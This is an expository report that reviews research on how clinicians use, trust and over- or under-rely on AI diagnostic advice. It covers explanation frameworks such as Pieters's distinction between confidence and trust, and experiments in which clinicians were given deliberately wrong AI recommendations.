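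AI advice can do harm when there are three possible truths about a patient. In one example, treatment greatly helps severe patients, slightly helps low-risk ones and harms those with a contraindication (a condition that makes the treatment unsafe). Without AI, the decision-maker finds it worthwhile to gather diagnostic information first. Some AI advice makes them confident enough to skip that step, and their decisions then get worse on average, even though the advice was informative. Breathlessness has many causes besides clots, so real cases are often closer to this example than to a yes-or-no question. A physician who skips a leg ultrasound after seeing the AI's flag may be acting rationally to save effort but leaving the patient worse off.

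Some advice is neither right nor wrong, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated for it. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The results of a simulated trial always showed better survival with one treatment and similar side effects for both. A simulated AI model also made a prediction for each patient, which sometimes contradicted the trial results. Four of the patients would not have qualified for the trial and were also unlike anyone in the model's training data. The harm threshold still applies to such choices in principle, but the harms depend partly on the patient, who may prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects. A physician who follows the model without asking what the patient prefers has relied on it inappropriately,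 even if its survival prediction is accurate.

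## What an explanation must deliver when there is an alternative

Embolism software can show a physician more than the flag, but what it should show depends on what the physician will do with the information. Wolter Pieters gave one answer in *Explanation and trust*, a 2010 report that became a journal article in 2011. Pieters applied Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust to electronic voting and to expert systems, which are programs that suggest solutions, such as a diagnosis, to problems that normally need a human expert.

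### Explaining for confidence and explaining for trust

Pieters concentrates on two aims of explanation, justification and transparency. Justification gives reasons why an answer is good, and transparency shows how the system reached it. An explanation-for-confidence justifies the output without revealing the system's inner workings, so that people feel comfortable using the system without having to consider other options. An explanation-for-trust reveals some of those workings, and with them some of the risks, so that people can compare the system with an alternative.

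Pieters's main example is voting. In the Netherlands, each voter had only one way to vote, on paper or on a machine, and the local authority decided which. Voters could not avoid the machines, so the government needed them to have confidence in them. To give voters that confidence, it was enough to say that the machines were faster and more accurate than paper, or that an accreditation body had tested them. In British pilot schemes, voters could choose among several methods. An explanation of how each method protected their votes could help them choose, and if a method proved insecure, the government could drop it from later pilots.

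A Dutch pressure group then compared electronic voting machines with paper voting and drew attention to the machines' risks. Once people saw paper as an alternative, they wanted to know how the machines worked, which the existing machines could not show them. The Netherlands gave up electronic voting, and paper has been the only option since the law changed in 2009.

Pieters argues that, because voters had no choice, it was "sensible" for the Dutch government to insist for so long that nothing was wrong. This seems too generous, since voters who can't choose at the polling station can still campaign for a different system, as the pressure group did. Similarly, when a hospital makes its software compulsory, its physicians may have no choice on the ward, but the managers who could buy different software still need an explanation-for-trust.

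Pieters also distinguishes four levels of detail. (The examples from embolism software are not his.)

| Level of detail | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | The explanation fails | "Clot suspected" |
| Low (why?) | Explanation-for-confidence, justification | "The dye stops abruptly in this artery" |
| High (how?) | Explanation-for-trust, transparency | How the software tells a clot from a blur, and when it confuses them |
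| Too high | The explanation fails | The millions of numbers inside the network |

How much detail an explanation needs depends on what the user wants to do. Telling voters that an accreditation body approved a voting machine may give them confidence, but it isn't enough if they want to compare the machine with paper. A complete record of a program's reasoning can reduce the confidence of someone who wanted only a few pointers. In tests of a Dutch internet voting system, overly complicated procedures for verifying votes made people trust the system less. Pieters adds that too much information, like too little, can prevent informed consent, because excess detail can lead people to refuse without understanding what they are refusing.

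The table puts the kind and amount of information on one scale, although they can vary separately. A physician may learn more about how the software fails from the six words "unreliable when the patient has moved" than from a page about its design. Opening the box and comparing options are also separate. The source code of a voting machine opens the box completely, yet Pieters accepts that it would explain nothing to the general public. A record of who was right when the software and physicians disagreed allows a comparison without opening the box. The comparison matters more to a clinician, and opening the box is only one way to get it.

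### When users ask how a system works

Pieters argues that AI users mainly want justification. The black box is "not necessarily a problem" as long as they have confidence in the system's decisions, and they ask how it works only when they suspect an error. Pieters did not conclude that medical expert systems must explain their workings to every user.

Pieters arranges users' questions in a tree. The user of an expert system first asks why it made a decision, and the system lists the facts that support it. A doubtful user then asks how it got from the facts to the decision, and it lists its steps. If the user asks why it takes those steps, only the designer can answer. With secure systems, people start instead by asking how the system protects them, because nobody can tell from an election result whether someone tampered with it. The user of an expert system at least sees an answer and can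 ask whether it makes sense.

This account applies only partly to clinical AI. When the software flags a clot, a physician can often check it by looking at the artery. But when the software misses a clot and reports a clear scan, nothing on the screen looks wrong, much as an incorrect election result can look normal.

Pieters says that users who can choose between alternatives need an explanation-for-trust. Clinicians can usually choose their own judgement over the AI's advice, so by this rule they should nearly always need one. This is in tension with the framework's account of expert systems, which treats the need for such an explanation as an exception.

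Showing the software's workings with every flag would be excessive. In the invented example of 1,000 scans, the physician and the software agree on 760, and a physician who has already seen the same clot has little left to decide. But waiting until the physician is suspicious to show the workings is risky, because nothing prompts a question on the 40 scans where both are wrong. The physician may also need information that does not exist yet, such as how the software performs on blurred scans, and nobody can test that while a patient waits for treatment.

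The option of relying on human judgement therefore changes what information must be available more than what the software must display. Someone has to find out in advance where the software fails, and the physician has to know this before the first disagreement. The software could then display a warning on every blurred scan, whether or not the physician has doubts.

### What the choosing clinician needs

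A clinician who has to choose between AI advice and an alternative needs four things:

1. Grounds for this output: evidence about this patient that supports the advice.
2. Known failure conditions: the kinds of patient, scan or record on which the system does badly.
3. A way to check the advice against the patient, for example by looking at an artery or repeating a measurement.
4. Evidence comparable with the clinician's own, in terms that the clinician uses and with the rival possibilities included.

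Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that AI should be justifiable, which they distinguish from being explainable. They draw on a distinction from the philosophy of action between a motivating reason, which led someone to act, and a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. On a chest scan, for example, a gap in the dye is a normative reason to diagnose a clot, and it supports the diagnosis whether or not the software responded to it.

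Clinicians already ask for some information about when a tool might fail. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes research in which practitioners wanted to know what data a tool contained and how recent its model was. They also wanted more guidance on interpreting its explanations.

Fourth, an explanation must cover the alternatives as well as the option the AI recommends. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where an AI recommends the one with the shortest path. If it draws the path to that exit only, the person still has to work out the other two. Fok and Weld predict that the drawing would help only if it showed the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, a physician who is unsure whether a shadow is a clot or a blur needs the evidence for both.

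Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for Complementarity*, built a prototype for diagnosing thyroid disease. The clinician decides which diagnoses to explore, and the system helps the clinician think about them without recommending one. It shows which inputs matter most, how changing them would alter the output, and which earlier patients were similar. This makes comparison easy, but if the software diagnoses more accurately than the clinician, withholding its diagnosis deprives the clinician of valuable evidence.

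### Heat maps, feature lists, scores and citations

The red blob on the chest scan is most useful for showing the physician where to look, since a clot in a small branch of an artery may be obvious once pointed out. It is a much weaker reason to believe the software, because it does not show what in that area mattered. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, points out that clinicians have to fill this "interpretability gap" themselves, and that they are likely to assume the software relied on the same features they would have. A physician who half sees a clot will take the blob as agreement. Holm suggests adding text that names the important feature. That would help, although the text could also misdescribe the software.

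Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that the programs behind heat maps are themselves opaque, so they only explain one opaque program with another. This objection is too sweeping, because anyone can understand the method of covering one patch of the scan at a time. But the method does not explain why covering a particular patch lowered the score.

Heat maps sometimes expose an error, for instance when the highlighted area lies outside the lungs. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because software often makes mistakes for reasons that look credible. A physician may also reject a correct answer because the map looks absurd.

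A feature list uses the clinician's own terms, and the clinician can check many of its entries. If low blood pressure accounts for 8 points of a patient's sepsis risk, a nurse can measure it again. But the clinician can't tell from the list whether the total is right. Changing an input and recalculating the output, as the thyroid prototype does, would help. If the patient takes steroids, which can raise the white-cell count without infection, the clinician could see what the score would be with a normal count and judge how much of the alarm to discount.

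Certainty scores are the easiest form of explanation to combine with the physician's own estimate, and the physician can compare the result directly with the threshold for treatment. But a score doesn't include the reasons behind it, and scores that are accurate overall may be much too high for blurred scans. A physician who can see that a scan is blurred should therefore not treat a score of 0.87 as an 87% probability.

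Citations are most useful for general questions, such as the right dose of blood thinner for patients with poor kidney function. The physician still has to decide whether the cited guideline fits a particular patient, and the model may have left out a source that recommends something else.

None of these displays meets the second requirement by itself. Only tests on many patients can show that the software does badly on blurred scans, but the result could be stated in one line next to the flag.

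### Whether accuracy is enough

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinicians need explanations at all and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They identify the philosopher Alex John London as a figurehead for those who put accuracy before explanation.

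London argues that because medicine knows so little about causes, careful testing is better evidence than a plausible account of a mechanism. Doctors have long prescribed lithium to stabilise mood, for example, because evidence shows that it works, although they are not sure why. London also argues that preferring a less accurate system because people can understand it puts patients at risk. In a passage that Rubegni and colleagues quote, London warns that when people rank explanation above testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted, and progress is delayed".

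One reply is that AI differs from a drug because its performance may not carry over to another hospital. Blackman and Veerapen cite software for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development, but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. Another reply is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient went into the decision, and can decide against it if the trials included few similar patients.

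Blackman and Veerapen answer that a clinician can also compare the patient with the people in an AI system's training data, and that problems such as poor lighting concern the quality of the system, not whether its outputs come with explanations. This seems right, but the clinician can make the comparison only if the developer discloses the training data and the known failures. London, who wants hospitals to use each system only for tasks on which it has been validated, has no reason to object to such disclosure. So the argument for accuracy doesn't remove the second requirement, even if it defeats a general demand to explain how systems work internally.

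London also discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low risk. They did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Some researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the effect of asthma. London replies that the network was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that it would be a mistake to use its predictions to decide who needs that care. This is a good defence of the network, but a physician who sees only "low risk" does not know whether the prediction assumes the usual care.

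The choice between accuracy and understanding may also be avoidable. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, cite work in which interpretable models performed as well as the best opaque ones. Where such a model exists, a hospital seems to have little reason to prefer the opaque one. They also report replies to London. Christian Herzog argues that trust needs justification and accountability as well as accuracy, while Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want explanations to offer causal hypotheses that researchers can test. This last demand suits research better than a ward, where a physician has no time to test a hypothesis about the software.

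London's case is strongest in emergencies. Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler (2024), in *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?*, argue that a well-designed black box may be ethically preferable to a badly designed explainable system when time is short. A physician with two minutes to decide has no time to study a list of the features behind the software's advice, but can remember that the software does badly on blurred scans.

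*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) defends explanations as the main tool against a loss of human control that clinical testing alone cannot prevent. Blackman and Veerapen think many such arguments wrongly assume that using unexplained AI means automating decisions, or that clinicians would use nothing else. A physician who also examines the patient can treat an unexplained flag as one piece of evidence among several. This is a fair correction, but it makes the fourth requirement more important, because a physician who doesn't know whether the flag is based on a shadow they also noticed can't tell how much it adds to their own evidence.

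### From reliable output to justified action

Durán and Jongsma agree with London that clinicians can have good reason to believe a black box. Their indicators of reliability are tests against known answers, checks that a result does not depend on quirks of the model, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. If a system for calculating chemotherapy doses does well on these, staff are justified in believing a dose it recommends is right.

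Some argue that accuracy alone does not justify acting on a system's output. Suppose a system detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first, but they set different thresholds for treatment because they weigh the harms of unnecessary and delayed treatment differently. Greater accuracy would therefore not settle their disagreement.

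The first half of their view, that an AI's reliability justifies believing its advice, holds only when the physician knows nothing else about the case. A physician who has looked at the chest scan and seen no clot needs to know how often the AI has been right when its output differed from the physician's reading.

Holm accepts that testing may be enough for some decisions, but not for those that doctors and patients make together. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why this operation is likely to work better than the alternatives. She needs that information, but it may not have to come from the software. Trial results on survival and side effects after each treatment might inform her better than an account of how the system ranked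 the treatments.

### The opacity of human judgement

A rule that physicians must not act on judgements nobody can explain seems to exclude many human judgements as well. Durán and Jongsma report that Zerilli and colleagues argue against holding AI to a higher standard of transparency than people, whose decisions are also hard to inspect. Pieters suggests in a footnote that the mind is more of a black box than a computer, because people designed computers but not the mind. Pieters adds that this apparently does not make us trust computers more.

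The reasons people give for a judgement are not always the ones that led them to it. A radiologist may recognise a clot in half a second and put together the supporting argument afterwards. If an explanation had to reveal how someone actually reached a judgement, many good radiologists could not explain theirs.

The objection works against anyone who demands full transparency only from machines. It is much weaker against the four requirements, because a radiologist can point to the gap in the dye without any insight into their own mind. Physicians also know something about when colleagues are likely to make mistakes, such as late in a night shift or outside their speciality.

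### Explanations that let people check the answer

The radiologist's argument helps even if it is an afterthought, because the physician can see the gap in the dye. Fok and Weld claim that explanations help only by making answers checkable in this way, and they list 29 experimental comparisons as support. In the five where they judged that the explanation made the answer checkable, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not do better, and in the remaining three it did so even without the explanation. Only one of the 29 comparisons was clinical, on sepsis treatment, so the pattern is only suggestive for medicine.

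Checking the evidence that AI software highlights can often confirm that something is present, but not that it is absent. If the software marks a suspected clot in the lungs, a physician can look at that spot and confirm it. If the spot is only a blur, there could still be a clot elsewhere in the lungs. When the software reports no clot, there is no spot to check, and the physician would have to search every artery to verify the result.

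On this view, it hardly matters for a single decision whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. That seems right for the chest scan, since a heat map that misrepresents the software is still useful if it leads the physician to a real clot. But the view seems wrong for a risk score that the physician can't verify, because, as Mattioli and Pelillo warn, a plausible but unfaithful explanation can make people too sure of the answer.

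*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends explanations that only approximate how a black box works. It argues that they can improve users' understanding of a system's behaviour, make clinicians who use AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Holm compares such explanations to the ideal gas law, which simplifies how real gases behave but still explains a good deal. But physicists know when the gas law is inaccurate, and a clinician would need to know the same about an approximate explanation, so the second requirement applies to explanations as well as to the advice.

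Fok and Weld allow that faithful explanations can help developers find faults and auditors inspect a system, even if they do little for individual decisions. This suggests a division of labour in which specialists examine how the system works and give clinicians a short account of where it fails. Pieters describes such delegation as exchanging one's own trust for confidence. The clinician still chooses whether to follow the system's advice, but relies on the specialists' account without checking it.

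### Whether explanations produce trust

Developers often hope that explanations will make clinicians trust their systems. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) call this the Explainability-Trust Hypothesis in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, and quote a dozen papers that connect explanations with trust. Experiments do not support it as a general rule, since explanations sometimes leave trust unchanged or reduce it. Kästner and colleagues suggest three reasons. A person may already trust the system as much as possible, the explanation may reveal a fault, or the person may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to evaluate the system.

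Including Pieters's paper among the dozen is a little unfair. The quoted sentence, that artificial agents must explain their decisions to gain trust, comes from the introduction. Pieters goes on to say that explanations can fail, and that a bad explanation-for-trust may even cause distrust.

An explanation can also succeed when it reveals a fault and lowers trust. A physician who learns that the software confuses blurs with clots should trust it less on blurred scans. Trust in Luhmann's sense is a choice, and an explanation succeeds if it enables the physician to choose well, even if the physician then calls the radiologist.

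Kästner and colleagues recommend that developers aim for trustworthiness rather than trust. They define a system as trustworthy for a particular person if it works properly in its context and that person would be justified in believing so. Explanations can help provide that justification. On this definition, the same cancer software may be trustworthy for the engineer who understands it but not for an oncologist who has no insight into it. This shows why a clinician can lack good grounds for using an accurate system, although the definition is odd if trustworthiness belongs to the software alone.

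Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, conclude that on the monitoring account of trust, a physician who opens a heat map to test a suspicious flag is monitoring the software, so the explanation does not increase the physician's trust. But the checking may make the physician and the software more reliable as a pair, which may give patients better reason to trust the pair. Patients can then trust the AI partly because physicians do not trust it completely. This paradox disappears on Luhmann's account, but patients may still have better reason to trust the pair, provided the physician's checks catch more errors than they introduce.

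Healthcare professionals may not expect explanations to create trust either. In *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, 41 of them answered a questionnaire and six gave interviews. They ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust, but still consistently asked for explanations as a tool for their own use. The sample is small. The two findings are compatible, since a clinician can want an explanation to help decide whether to follow advice without expecting it to make the advice more convincing.

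## How clinicians respond to right and wrong advice

Researchers usually test whether clinicians can tell good AI advice from bad by including some wrong advice and counting how many people follow it. Many clinicians follow the wrong advice, and they also reject a good deal of correct advice. These rejections are easier to overlook because a physician who ignores a correct flag tends to look independent rather than careless.

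### Early experiments with X-rays and mammograms

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist. Participants rated the quality of the advice and then gave their own diagnosis.

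Radiologists performed 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians performed 38% better. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so we can't tell how much of each gap came from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice misleading. The physicians also had no chance to form their own view before seeing the advice. Gaube and colleagues point out that in ordinary practice they would look at the X-ray themselves before asking a colleague.

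The paper also describes large differences between individuals. About 28% of the radiologists misjudged both cases that came with wrong advice, and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Gaube and colleagues call physicians who got both wrong "susceptible" and those who got both right "critical", but two cases are very little evidence for sorting people into types. If every radiologist had an even chance of being misled each time, about a quarter would be misled twice and a quarter not at all, which is close to the 28% observed for each. Differences between the X-rays were clearer, with wrong advice doing particular harm where the abnormality lay in a known blind spot, such as behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs.

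Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong, a drop that inexperience can't explain. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as signals that need confirmation, because a reading session set up by researchers differs from a normal working day.

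### Following wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice misleads physicians who have been trained to use AI and are free not to consult it. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference works. Half of the physicians saw the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

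Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to graded the answers, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The group with unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

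Bad advice probably did more damage per case than these averages suggest, because only three of the second group's six cases contained errors. If that group did as well as the first on the other three, the whole gap of about 14 points in first-choice diagnoses came from the flawed cases, where it would have been about 29 points. The trial can't show whether physicians with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have without AI, because both groups had the model. The training may also have helped, but the trial can't confirm this because no untrained physicians took part.

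A physician who gets feedback might at least learn that a system is unreliable. In the first experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were uninformative, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

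The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled less sensitive. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50, because 70% of patients recover with the drug and 20% recover without it. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

Following the labels hid the evidence against them. At the programmed rates, a physician who treats 89% of one group and 56% of the other will see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and only about 14 of the 30 others. The labels seem to come true, although the whole difference comes from who got the drug. To see this, the physician has to compare only the treated patients in each group, and they recover equally often. (The false labels also cost about five recoveries in every 30 patients, since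 the drug would have helped both groups equally.)

That excuse did not apply in the second experiment, with 118 physicians, because the drug had no effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating for both groups was zero.

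The ratings near 70 suggest that physicians judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, which was about 70% of the time in both experiments, and ignored the untreated patients. People often make this mistake about causes without any AI. It does not explain why physicians rated the drug about 20 points lower for the other group, whose treated patients recovered just as often. That difference must have come from the label, either directly or because physicians had tried the drug on fewer of those patients. Physicians who gave more doses to the "less sensitive" patients did rate the drug as more effective for them.

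Vinas and colleagues allow that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them that the AI was experimental, and medical training teaches doctors to follow an established classification unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons are a good defence of the first ten or so decisions, but a weaker one of the final ratings, because by then the physicians had watched all 60 patients and were judging what the drug had done for them.

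This report has less evidence on nurses than on physicians, although nurses use a lot of clinical software. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a pilot study of 59 registered nurses and nine physicians. Each participant worked through 21 short cases and accepted or rejected a language model's diagnosis and recommendation for each one. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation was right and gained or lost ten points depending on their decision.

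They accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, exactly half. They also rejected 112 of the 680 right ones, or about one in six. (That second count includes 26 cases in which no decision was recorded within the 45 seconds allowed. Without unrecorded decisions, participants rejected 13% of the right recommendations and accepted 52% of the wrong ones.)

Participants accepted about 84% of the right advice and half of the wrong advice. They made the better choice in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted everything and 52% if they had rejected everything. So they had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, though not nearly enough to make such a poor system safe. Oddly, they went on accepting so much of the advice after feedback had shown them how often the system failed. One reason may be that the task gave them no way to propose a diagnosis of their own. Someone unsure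 what is wrong with a patient has little basis for rejecting a plausible recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues note that the task did not test independent diagnosis, which is not the usual work of most nurses.

### Rejecting right advice

Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified skin images with AI advice. The dermatologists relied more on right advice than on wrong advice, but mostly kept their own answers. People who do this have high relative self-reliance, because they keep their right answers when the AI is wrong, but low relative AI reliance, because they miss many chances to correct their wrong answers. Whether that is a fault depends on how accurate they are compared with the AI.

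*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026), a synopsis of a *JAMA* article, reports that algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because an algorithm produced it, appears in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among highly expert decision-makers. This count of studies doesn't show how much advice people reject, or how much of it they should have followed, but it suggests that clinicians don't simply accept all the AI advice they receive.

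The best-known sign of under-reliance in medicine comes from a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues. Fifty physicians worked on written diagnostic cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some with only the usual resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sánchez reports that the model alone scored 92%.

The assisted physicians scored 16 points below the model, which scored 92%. Some of them probably saw correct answers and rejected them. Others may never have received the advice that scored 92%, because the trial only gave them access to the model, and they could have asked it about a single detail or left out part of the case. The gap combines these two problems, which call for different remedies, with any points the physicians lost by writing up their answers less completely than the model did.

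A related trial was about management, meaning what to do for a patient once the likely diagnosis is known. In it, 92 physicians worked through complex cases with no single correct answer. Physicians with GPT-4 did significantly better than those without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone. So GPT-4 helped with decisions about treatment and risk, but did not measurably help with diagnosis. That fits how clinicians use AI, since they ask the OpenEvidence platform far more about treatment and management than about diagnosis.

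*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether physicians will change their minds. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor describing a strange tired feeling and slight breathlessness after a walk, and saw an ECG with a subtle abnormality. They answered four multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after getting help from GPT-4. For the first two questions, everyone saw the same prepared response. For the other two, they could ask the model whatever they liked. Half of the physicians saw a white man as the patient and half saw a Black woman, to test whether the AI would also worsen racial or gender bias.

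Before seeing the model's advice, only 12% of physicians gave the recommended answer to the opening question, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% would have arranged a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have waited a week. After seeing the advice, physicians raised their average score across the four questions from 47% to 65% in the group that saw the man, and from 63% to 80% in the group that saw the woman. Both groups improved by about 18 percentage points, so the AI left the existing gap between them about the same.

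This is good evidence that physicians don't simply cling to a first answer. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because there was only one patient and no group that reconsidered its answers without a model. The model had also received a written summary stating that the ECG was abnormal, whereas the physicians had to spot that for themselves. (Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without the ECG finding.)

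When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. This is more worrying than the paper's results because most of the physicians had started with that answer. With the later version of the model, many of them might have had their answer confirmed instead of corrected, and would have had no reason to reconsider it.

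### What happens in clinics

Experiments that give physicians 75 minutes for six cases while a researcher watches differ from ordinary practice. The strongest evidence from practice comes from breast screening in Sweden, where the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. According to Sánchez's summary, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. They detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

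The trial did not record a first opinion before the AI's advice, so it can't show how often radiologists changed their minds. But they probably did not dismiss most of the AI's correct warnings, since they found so many more cancers, and they did not accept every false alarm, or they would have called back many more healthy women. AI also helped in a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, where software that marks possible growths during the examination raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

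In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a language-model chatbot, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists from 24 fields at two hospitals in western China. Before the appointment, patients in two of the three groups spent about three and a half minutes telling the chatbot about their symptoms, one group alone and the other with help from staff. The chatbot then wrote a report for the specialist with the patient's history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. For the third group, specialists got only the patient's age and sex. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for the third group.

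The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each chatbot report, conditions that seem ideal for automation bias. To look for it, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish notes written after reading a report from notes written without one. The classifier did little better than guessing. The researchers also found no significant difference between the groups in five parts of the notes, including diagnosis and treatment. They call this compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

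That conclusion goes a little too far, because when the advice is usually right, copying it barely changes the average note. If the chatbot correctly suggests bronchitis, a hurried specialist who writes "bronchitis" without much thought will produce the same note as one who examined the patient carefully. The comparison does make it unlikely that the chatbot generally pushed specialists towards unusual diagnoses or treatments.

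In a second comparison, the specialists' notes matched the chatbot's diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and its choice of tests in 70.7%. For each part of the report, the notes clearly disagreed with the chatbot in fewer than 6% of cases, and in the rest the specialist had left that part blank. When specialists wrote a diagnosis, it therefore agreed with the chatbot's more than 90% of the time. The chatbot may have been right that often, or the specialists may have gone along with it. Only an independent check of the diagnosis, or a specialist's opinion recorded before seeing the chatbot's, could show which.

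### Why the results differ

The experiments that report the most harm gave people unusually bad advice, and differed in what participants could consult instead.

| Study | Participants | Wrong advice | What they could use besides the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 138 radiologists, 127 other physicians | 2 of 8 cases | The X-ray and a case history |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases, in one group | The case description and reference works |
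| Vinas and colleagues | 105 and 118 physicians | Labels unrelated to the truth | Only how earlier patients had fared |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 physicians | 11 of 21 cases | The case description |

No hospital would knowingly keep a system that is wrong on half of its cases, so the overall scores from these experiments don't predict what would happen on a ward. The rates at which people accept right and wrong advice may apply elsewhere more reliably, but the same rates can help with a poor system and hurt with a good one. In the pilot study, nurses and physicians accepted about 84% of right recommendations and half of the wrong ones. They made better choices than they would have by accepting everything, because the system was wrong so often. With a system that was right 95% of the time, the same acceptance rates would lead to the better choice in only about 82% of cases,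 and clinicians would do more harm by rejecting right advice than good by catching errors. If the system were right about 75% of the time, they would do as well by accepting everything.

People would probably behave differently if the advice were more accurate. Choudhury and colleagues cite research by Kahr and colleagues in which people trusted and relied on advice more when it came from a more accurate model. But someone who has seen a hundred correct flags in a row may look less carefully at the next one. An experiment with an error in every second case can't measure how well a clinician notices one error in a hundred, which is what overseeing a good system mostly requires.

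The evidence on expertise looks contradictory. Experienced mammogram readers performed badly when given wrong suggestions, as did many of the radiologists studied by Gaube and colleagues. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation, while laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%. When the AI was right, laypeople's accuracy improved by about 13%.

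How clinicians respond to advice depends partly on their expertise in the specific task, rather than on their profession. Lyndsay syndrome doesn't exist, so physicians knew no more about it than anyone else, and they behaved much like the internet users in an earlier version of the same experiment. Radiologists know chest X-rays better than emergency physicians do, and fewer of them misdiagnosed every case in which the advice was wrong. Expertise lowers the risk from bad advice without removing it. It also lowers the benefit of good advice, because experts have fewer mistakes to correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all of the advice was right, the physicians with less training in the task gained considerably from the AI.

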